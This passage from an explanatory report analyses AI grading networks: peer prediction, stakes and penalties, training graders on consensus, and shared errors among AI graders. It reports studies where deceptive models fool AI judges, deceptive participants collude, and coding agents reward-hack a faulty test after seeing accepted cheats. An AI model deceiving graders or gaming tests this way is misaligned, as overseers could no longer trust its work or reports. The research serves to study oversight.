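Qiu and colleagues also compared how well AI judges and peer prediction tell honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with gaps of more than 100 times. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's prediction and gets a lower score. The pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

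However, the results varied with the models used. In comparisons between honest and deceptive versions of the same model, the honest answer scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions. The best result came from an expert larger than the participants.

Identifying correct answers is a separate task, and here the size of the expert made a large difference. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answer was correct:

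| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even good scores tend to have low correlations with a right/wrong label. That doesn't explain the negative correlations, which mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers, so a network that did this would need some ground truth.

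The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject. Averaged by subject, it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A literature review depends on both reasoning and knowledge of what has been published, so these results don't settle how well the method would grade one.

Collusion is a further weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers generally still scored higher, though the results were inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorems cover only participants who lie on their own, and Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to future research.

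The network also has to trust the expert. In theory, the method can pay experts for accurate predictions, which would give them a reason to be honest. The experiments didn't use these payments and assumed honest experts, partly because weak models seem less likely to deceive.

If a network used the same score for verdicts, reporting length could again pay better than grading. Two honest graders from the earlier example would earn about 0.13 each, while two that reported only length would earn ln 2, or about 0.69, each if the expert had only their verdicts. An expert that was also given the review might detect the pattern and predict the second verdict without the first, and reporting length would then earn nothing. But a very small expert may miss subtler cues that influence two large graders, so the weakness that helps it detect deception could make this problem worse.

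*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment on whether models can rank each other without payments. Three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models ranked one another's anonymised answers, along with their own. The researchers combined the six rankings with the Kemeny-Young method, which finds the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences, and compared the result with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes.

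On a general set of questions, the combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.37 with the human one, compared with 0.31 for the best single model. Averaged over a whole dataset, the correlation reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.91 in creative writing, but these figures are based on rankings of only six models. Combining the rankings also reduced the effect of self-preference. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked its own answers 3.0 on average, while the other models ranked them 3.9. Its combined rank was about 4.0 whether or not self-rankings were included.

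This is some evidence that a group of models can match people's rankings of answers better than a single model can, though people's preferences are not the same as correct grades. The experiment didn't test peer prediction, because no model was rewarded or penalized for its ranking.

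## What penalties can and cannot change in an AI grader

When an AI grader misses a trial, its operator loses the tokens. The penalty doesn't affect the grader itself, which will judge the next review the same way unless the operator intervenes. A penalty can therefore improve grades only by changing what the operator does. How much that helps depends on why the grade was wrong.

| Source of the wrong grade | Example | What money could change |
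|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | The grader finds the missing trial, but the operator submits "acceptable" because the review's developer paid for it | The operator's decision to submit a false grade |
| Carelessness | The operator never runs the grader, or doesn't let it open the references | Spending on computation |
| Sincere mistake | The operator runs a capable grader and submits its verdict, but the grader overlooked the trial | Which model the operator buys or how it trains that model, and which operators stay in the network |

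### Bought, random and copied grades

Stakes work best against operators who knowingly submit dishonest grades. Stakes make votes more expensive to buy, since a bribe has to cover the penalty.

Random voting is also easy to deter. An operator who flips a coin on a yes/no question matches the consensus half the time, and so loses money on average once the penalty exceeds the reward. With a reward of 6 tokens and a penalty of 8, the average loss is 1 token per review.

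A large stake can deter copying even if the network catches few copies. Suppose an operator saves 2 tokens per review by copying a friend's verdict. If the network can prove the copying, perhaps because both operators submitted identical written reasons, it takes the operator's whole stake of 100 tokens. Copying then loses money on average if the network catches more than one copy in 50. With a stake of 10 tokens, the network would have to catch more than one in five.

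A network can also limit the damage from false scores by giving less weight to reporters who submit them. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* simulated evaluators who inflated scores, lowered them, added random noise or cheated only now and then. Medians, trimmed averages and weights based on past behaviour generally kept the consensus closer to a stand-in for ground truth than a simple average did. After each job, the weights change as follows:

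new weight = old weight × (1 + λ(0.5 − d))

Here d is the evaluator's distance from the consensus as a share of the ten-point scale, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule penalizes large manipulations but not laziness. An evaluator that always submits a 5 is never more than five points from the consensus, so its d never exceeds 0.5 and its weight never falls. A grader that finds the missing trial and gives the review a 2 when the consensus is 8 has a d of 0.6, so its weight falls.

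### Paying for a better grader

Most operators probably won't take bribes or vote at random, but they do have to decide how much to spend on grading. If an operator matches the consensus with probability q, gaining R for a match and losing P otherwise, its average payment per vote is qR − (1 − q)P = q(R + P) − P. Raising q therefore raises the average payment by R + P times the increase in q.

Suppose a strong model costs 0.9 tokens more per item than a cheap one and matches the consensus 90% of the time instead of 85%. With R = 6 and P = 8, the better match rate is worth 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 tokens, which doesn't cover the extra cost:

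| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the consensus | 85% | 90% |
| Average payment | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Extra cost | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left over | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The strong model is more profitable to use only if the reward plus the penalty (R + P) exceeds 0.9/0.05 = 18. If the reward stays at 6, the penalty has to exceed 12. Larger stakes improve the grades here by making the strong model worth using, though they don't improve either model.

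The same calculation applies to computation. In the hospital's network, where R + P is 42, suppose letting a grader open all eighty references costs 2 tokens. Opening them pays only if it raises the chance of matching by at least 4.8 percentage points. It probably won't if the other graders read only the review, because they will miss whatever the references reveal.

An operator can also pay to run the same model several times and take the most common answer. The benefit is limited because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared two methods on 30 problems from a mathematics competition, each using an average of 3.2 model calls per problem. Repeated answers from one model got 36.7% right. Asking two different models, and consulting two more if they disagreed, got 70%. The models were solving problems rather than grading, but the result suggests that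 an operator with money to spend should add different models instead of running one model more times.

A reporter may spend even less by always reporting "acceptable" without running a grader. If the consensus is "acceptable" on nine reviews out of ten, this earns the same 4.6 tokens per review as using the strong model, with no computing costs. Larger stakes don't give the strong model an advantage, because both approaches match the consensus equally often.

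### When larger stakes protect the cheap model

The strong model's higher match rate also depends on what the other operators run. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the cheap one 85%, their errors are independent, and all copies of a model give the same verdict. If most of the panel runs the cheap model, that model's verdict is always the consensus. The strong model matches it when both are right or both are wrong:

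0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78

An operator who upgrades therefore goes from matching every time to matching 78% of the time. It loses 0.22 × (R + P) tokens per item, plus 0.9 for the better model. Larger stakes make the upgrade more expensive, because the loss from mismatches rises from 3.08 tokens per item when R + P = 14 to 22 when R + P = 100.

If most of the panel runs the strong model, the same stakes help, because an operator who switched to the cheap model would lose 3.08 tokens to save 0.9. A majority on either model is stable, and higher stakes reinforce whichever majority the network has. A new network whose operators begin with the cheapest adequate model could get stuck with it.

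Operators who lose money may also leave. This removes the worst operators, which changes the average quality of the graders without changing any one of them. With R = 6 and P = 8, an operator who matches 60% of the time earns 0.4 tokens per item, which won't cover a computing cost of 1 token.

But operators leave because they are unprofitable, and the most accurate ones may be the least profitable. Suppose the earlier operators, who match 85% and 90% of the time, run models that cost 1 and 1.9 tokens per item respectively. If new operators keep joining until the cheap model breaks even, the reward falls to about 2.59 tokens. At that reward, operators running the strong model lose 0.37 tokens per item, so they leave first.

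Some designs add to this pressure. The proof-of-quality network pays each evaluator for closeness to the consensus and then subtracts a charge for slowness:

payment = α(1 − d) − βC

C runs from 0 for the fastest grader to 1 for the slowest. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the slowest grader's score has to be one point closer to the consensus, on the ten-point scale, to earn as much as the fastest grader's. Like ZONIA's rating for speed, this penalty puts graders that take time to read the references at a disadvantage.

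### Telling the grader about the stakes

An operator could try to pass the incentive on to the grader by telling it that a wrong verdict will cost money. There is little evidence that this makes models more accurate. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found no significant effect from mentioning payment, and argues that language models have "no effort margin to adjust" because the prompt doesn't change the computation behind each query. That claim is too strong for models that write out their reasoning, since they can write more of it. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the threat of losing money made answers from Mistral 7B, a small older model, about 4% longer but didn't significantly change their quality. A promise of money slightly lowered the quality.

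Incentives in the prompt can also do harm. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on labeling people's occupations from texts without enough evidence, where the right response was "cannot determine". The model gave an unsupported label 17.0% of the time. A sentence offering payment for definite answers raised this to 29.3%, and one threatening to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7%. Telling a grader about the hospital's 20-token penalty might likewise make it less likely to report that it can't tell whether a trial is missing.

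### Agents that copy a penalised cheat

A network could instead show its graders which past reports it accepted and which it penalised. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how AI agents respond to such a record. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

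The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty visible test, which every correct program failed. They had instructions not to write code for specific test inputs and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An honest agent either failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. The conditions differed somewhat between experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

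| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed it and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

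The note about the audit and penalty reduced cheating, since 96% of agents in that experiment cheated without it. But with the note, two thirds still copied something that was recorded as punished. The AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. Acceptance seems to act as permission, and agents often mentioned it in their written reasoning. Agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct program can pass, and a penalty doesn't remove that information. Seeing honest work fail had a smaller effect. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

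A grading network could produce the same kind of record if it publishes every verdict with the reasons and payments. A grader could then see that short reviews of the abstract earned rewards, while the grader that found the missing trial lost 20 tokens. Publishing penalties for careless work might discourage some graders from doing careless work but teach others how to do it.

Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the record away from their graders and starting a new session for each review. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

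The choice of model mattered more than the penalty. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An operator who can either tell its grader about penalties or switch to a different model should probably switch.

This evidence applies only indirectly to grading. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and none of the agents stood to lose anything. An honest grader can also usually succeed, unlike an honest programmer facing a faulty test. The closest parallel to the faulty test is a review where the consensus will reject the correct grade.

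### Training a grader on agreement

A network's payments also create a record of which verdicts matched the consensus, and an operator could train its grader on that record. Unlike a warning in the prompt, this would change the model itself. The closest evidence comes from experiments that use majority agreement as the reward in training. Typically, a model answers each question many times, and training makes the most common answer more likely.

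Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way on three sets of problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before on new problems. On two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

Agreement among different models is closer to what a network would reward. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models from different developers on their joint vote over 700 mathematics problems, which gave more weight to models that answered consistently. The models' average accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.1%, and that of the joint vote from 48.7% to 50.9%. Training each model on its own majority answer raised average accuracy almost as much, to 35.2%, but left the joint vote slightly worse, at 48.1%. Yuan and colleagues explain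 the benefit of training on the joint vote by assuming that the models' biases are independent and average out to zero.

Liu also trained models on solutions whose answers matched the consensus of three other models. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics test by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for self-agreement and 5.5 for correct answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.5 points with consensus, 9.0 with self-agreement and 10.5 with correct answers, so consensus no longer had an advantage over self-agreement. Each figure comes from a single training run.

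A model can learn from a majority that is sometimes wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way training combines many problems into one update. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the majority is wrong on scattered problems for unrelated reasons, those errors mostly cancel out, and the correct majorities determine what the model learns.

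One experiment changed 20% of the correct labels in two ways and measured whether the training update still pointed in the right direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Random changes gave 1.01, which is 1 within the margin of error. Changing the same share by a rule based on answer length gave 0.29. At 31%, the length rule gave −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly the wrong way. Whether the consensus's errors follow a pattern therefore matters more than how often it is wrong. Training on correct labels still did better over time than training on labels with random errors.

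### How the training goes wrong

Training a model on agreement often makes it worse if the training continues long enough. On the largest set of problems, the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then got worse while its reward jumped. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. This strategy maximizes the reward because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

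Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that, of the models they tested, only those specialised in mathematics benefited from majority-vote training. A general 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions improved for a while, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tried many settings. Some delayed the collapse, but none prevented it in long runs on a large dataset. Their analysis shows why errors become entrenched. Training to completion on a fixed majority answer would multiply the odds of that answer by a constant. If the constant is 2, a grader that initially calls a bad review "acceptable" 60% of the time would do so 75%, 86%, 92% and 96% of the time after successive rounds. Actual training moves only part of the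 way in each round, but in the same direction.

The penalty for dissent also grows as agreement increases. A common training method divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. If a share v of the answers match the majority, a dissenting answer scores

−√(v/(1 − v))

The penalty for a dissenting answer is −1 when half the answers match, −3 at 90% and about −10 at 99%. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty applies whether or not the dissenting answer is right. In the hospital's case, the rare run in which the grader finds the missing trial would receive the heaviest penalty.

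Several methods can limit the damage. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes updating the model's reasoning but not its final answer, to stop it from settling on one answer for every question. The peer prediction score that Qiu and colleagues used for training doesn't reward plain agreement. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before accuracy falls, but an operator needs some questions with known answers to tell when to stop.

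Grading is probably a harder case than mathematics. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes rarely agree on one. Graders choose only between "acceptable" and "not acceptable", so all those that are wrong about a review agree with each other. They may also be wrong in the same direction. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. The judges' votes alone can't reveal such a bias, because agreement about quality and agreement from a shared bias can look the same (*VoirDire*, 2026).

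Suppose seven graders each catch 25% of bad reviews, and their errors are independent. At least four of the seven will catch the same bad review only about 7% of the time, so the consensus rates the other 93% of bad reviews "acceptable". An operator who trains its grader on that consensus teaches it to miss most of the bad reviews it used to catch. The grader could then match the consensus on 93% of bad reviews, up from about 71%, so the operator would earn more as its grader got worse.

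## Errors that AI graders share

The seven graders in that example failed because each missed most bad reviews. A panel of better graders can still fail if they all miss the same ones.

The argument for asking several graders goes back to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters choose between two answers, each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority vote is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards 100% as more voters join. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero. This is why larger Kleros juries can be more accurate on ordinary cases and less accurate on hard ones.

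AI graders are unlikely to err independently, since they learned from much of the same text. Even unrelated graders will tend to fail on the same reviews, because some reviews are harder than others.

### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent graders that would carry as much information as the actual panel. Let φ be the average correlation between two graders' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. If v is the variance of one grader's error, the share of a panel of k graders that is wrong has variance

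(v/k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of n independent graders would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.4, the hospital's seven graders are equivalent to 2.1 independent votes. The appeal panel's fifteen graders are equivalent to 2.3, so more than doubling the panel adds only 0.2 votes. n never exceeds 1/φ, which is 2.5 here, however large the panel is.

The formula uses only correlations between pairs of graders, so it can give the same number of effective votes to panels whose majorities are wrong at very different rates. Suppose three graders are each wrong on half the reviews, and every pair errs independently. Then φ = 0, and the formula gives three effective votes. If all three graders are right on a quarter of the reviews and exactly two are wrong on the rest, with each pair wrong equally often, the majority is wrong 75% of the time. If all three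 are wrong on a quarter of the reviews and exactly one is wrong on the rest, with each grader wrong equally often, the majority is wrong 25% of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends directly measuring how often all the models fail on the same question, because no way of choosing among their answers can then produce the right one. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, 17 models all failed 5.2% of the time, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions they had all answered. Whether any grader gets the right answer thus depends heavily on the subject, and a majority vote can still reject a right answer that only one grader gave.

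### Nine models worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective votes of a seemingly diverse panel of nine models from seven families: two from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Newer models have since overtaken most of them.

The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, and took the most common human label as correct. The correct answer therefore depends on shared human judgement, as it does when deciding whether a summary is fair.

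On the first dataset, MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli recorded which mistakes each model tended to make on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated panels whose members made those mistakes independently. The simulated panels were right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member.

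The other two datasets gave similar results, as did RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two AI responses:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single model | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

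RewardBench is the closest of these to grading AI outputs, and it has the lowest number of effective votes.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the models had erred independently. All nine models agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of those, so a unanimous verdict was wrong about one time in eleven. With independent errors, the rate would have been about one in 5,000.

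Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and on 22 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, fewer than half the annotators supported the "correct" label. But ambiguity explains only part of the result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

People did better, with ten of them worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100 rather than tracking the same ten people across items, and the same pool had decided which label was correct.

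Changing the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made hardly any difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the panel to 1.94 votes and 69.2% accuracy. An operator who pays for longer reasoning may therefore get a grader whose mistakes are more like other graders' mistakes.

### The same wrong answer from different companies

Much larger collections of models show the same pattern as Kohli's small panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choice. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture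 agreed on errors more often, but nearly every pair exceeded the random rate.

Models can also make the same errors in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some questions made shared errors more likely because they referred to a document the models didn't have, or to a court ruling from after their training. Graders can fail in the same way on a literature review if the crucial trial came out after every grader's training data ends and none of them searches for it.

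A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of them, and conclude that the collective "knows" the answers but that voting fails to extract them. However, with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

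Even a single grader may share errors with the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues had each model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. A grader that gets a question wrong will then fail right answers and pass wrong ones that match its own. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias towards models that merely make similar mistakes. They measured similarity as

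(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

The measure subtracts expected agreement because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two yes/no graders that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

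All nine graders that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model scored 51%.

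The hospital would therefore need to do more than exclude graders from the company that made the reviewing model. Graders from other companies may have overlooked the missing trial for the same reason the reviewing model did.

### Whether better models err more alike

Both of these studies found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found the same relationship after accounting for company, architecture and size. Both studies compared models of differing ability at one point in time, mostly from 2024 and earlier, so their results are better evidence about strong and weak models than about a trend over the years.

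Newer evidence is thinner and mixed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the error scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated across 62 questions (0.12), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. That result for Claude and Gemini covers one pair of models on a small test, and in Kohli's panel they were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. Manrique and colleagues found that the four strongest models formed a tight cluster, but they measured how often models chose the same option, which rises automatically as models get more questions right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77.

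Overall, the correlation has probably risen with capability, though by an unknown amount in the newest models. A rise would not mean that panels are getting worse. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, divides errors into those that models have in common and those peculiar to one model, and assumes that progress removes the second kind faster. Suppose a blind spot makes seven graders all fail on some reviews, and they err independently on the rest:

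| | Older graders | Newer graders |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which all fail | 5% | 4% |
| Error rate of one grader | 20% | 6% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Effective votes of seven graders | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Error rate of the majority | 6.4% | 4.0% |

The newer panel makes fewer mistakes than the older one, despite having less than half as many effective votes. But using seven graders instead of one now removes only one third of the errors, down from about two thirds with the older graders. The hospital would be paying seven operators for an improvement of two percentage points.

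### Where panels help

Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because finding the best member usually requires an answer key. Without one, a hospital might end up with any of the graders. The 15 models in the Colombian study averaged about 75% accuracy, so the majority vote beat a randomly chosen model by almost ten points on average, and it did better than 11 of the 15. Kohli's panel beat its average member on MNLI by about four and a half points. Kohli also cites a 2024 study in which panels of smaller models outperformed a single large one on six datasets.

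Panels help less when every member is already good. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, on judging whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single model. Two of its three members came from the same family. Debate between the models reduced accuracy in every configuration, apparently because a confident wrong verdict could make a grader that had been right change its verdict. The graders were also given the reference answers. Without those, they would have had to rely more on what they learned in training, and gaps they shared could cause more errors.

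A panel also protects against a grader that malfunctions or cheats. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) tested 13 models as judges and deliberately corrupted some of their scores. Its method of combining scores tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. With 30% of judges corrupted, three small models totaling 38 billion parameters did better than the best single judge, which had 675 billion. Oracle networks were built to handle this kind of danger, in which a minority of reporters is faulty and the rest are sound. Combining scores this way does not protect against a blind spot that most of the honest graders share.

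### How shared errors drive out better graders

An ordinary panel loses accuracy when its graders share errors. A network with reputation and slashing can lose its best graders as well.

Suppose five operators grade a long series of reviews. Three run graders built on the same base model, and these graders always vote alike and are right 70% of the time. The other two run different models that are each right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent of each other and of the first three graders' errors.

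The three similar graders always form the majority, so the network is right 70% of the time. They match the consensus on every review. Each independent grader matches it when it and the shared model are both right or both wrong:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The network therefore gives the less accurate graders a perfect record. Agreement nearly tracked accuracy when errors were independent, but here it ranks the graders in reverse order of accuracy. If each grader's reputation settles at its rate of agreement, the three similar graders' share of the vote rises from 60% to 69%.

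Slashing adds to the effect. With the earlier reward of 6 tokens and penalty of 8, and the earlier costs of a cheap and a strong model, the operators earn the following per review:

| | Each of the three similar graders | Each of the two independent graders |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 90% |
| Matches the consensus | 100% | 66% |
| Average payment | 6.00 | 1.24 |
| Computing cost | 1.00 | 1.90 |
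| Left over | 5.00 | −0.66 |

In 100 reviews, each independent grader pays a penalty 34 times, including 27 times when its grade was right. Its operator does best by leaving or switching to the shared model.

Peer prediction still ranks the similar graders above the independent ones. If half the reviews are acceptable and the network pairs each grader with every other in turn, the rule that subtracts agreement across different items pays the similar graders an average of 0.33 per review and the independent ones 0.20. Like output length in the earlier example, the shared model's mistakes are a signal that several graders can agree on without being right.

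The network could have done much better with the same five graders by counting the three similar ones as one voter. The majority of the resulting three voters would be right 93.6% of the time. The effective number of votes alone would not have revealed the problem. An average correlation of 0.3 gives the panel 2.3 effective votes, even though a single model decides every grade.

Once the independent graders leave, the network also loses the split votes that help challengers find errors. The shared model gets 30 of every 100 reviews wrong, and while the independent graders are present, at least one of them dissents on nearly all of those 30. After they leave, the network is still wrong on 30 reviews in 100, but every vote is unanimous. No reporter has a reason to dispute a grade that its own grader also gave, and an outsider can't tell the bad verdicts from the good ones without checking the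 reviews.

An appeal may not help even while the independent graders remain. If 60% of all potential reporters run the shared model, they will form a majority on about 79% of panels of fifteen. Those panels will repeat the original mistake unless the challenger's evidence changes the model's verdict.

### Choosing graders that differ

Recruiting graders from different companies does not necessarily prevent shared errors. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. In the full panel, the three most correlated pairs each matched models from different companies.

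Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a reduction in correlation may achieve little. If two graders wrongly accept bad work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, they both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent graders would have by chance. Suppose two graders each accept 25% of bad reviews and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 13.0% of bad reviews get past both graders. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 11.1%. Lowering each grader's error rate to 20% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 9.8%.

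Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models within a family and across families, using a simple classifier on each model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families than within them. Anyone choosing between a more accurate grader and a more unusual one for a network should therefore not assume that the unusual one will catch more errors.

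A better measure of difference between models may help a little more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models constructed their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of responses together, because two texts with the same underlying structure take up less space. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they compared the results with those for the same responses with their characters shuffled. Pairs of models that differed more by this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest.

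They then used the measure to select panels of five. Under majority voting, the most diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally capable models. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 versus 71.6. The method needs no answer key, which suits a grading network. But the network would have to choose its reporters by model instead of at random, and would need a way to confirm which model each operator runs. Tieman and Markou also found little diversity among the 20 companies whose models they tested.

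### Weighting votes for dependence

A network could keep the same graders but give less weight to those who tend to vote alike. Kohli tested whether better formulas for combining votes could recover the lost accuracy. One, the Dawid-Skene method, estimates each grader's pattern of errors from agreement alone, much as a reputation system does but in more detail. On MNLI it scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. Weighting votes by the graders' true accuracy reached only 72.2%. Across all four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

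A third method used the correlations to set the weights, with erratic results. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, closing a fifth of the gap, but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. It also needed correct answers to learn the weights. Another method, CARE, models the hidden influences that graders share and has reduced aggregation error by up to 25% in other tests. Kohli didn't test it but expects it to run into the same limit.

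Without correct answers, it is harder to tell whether graders agree because they share errors, since excellent graders also vote alike. Suppose the three similar graders in the earlier example were right 99% of the time. Their votes would still match, and counting them as one vote would let the two weaker graders outvote them.

### Detecting shared errors without an answer key

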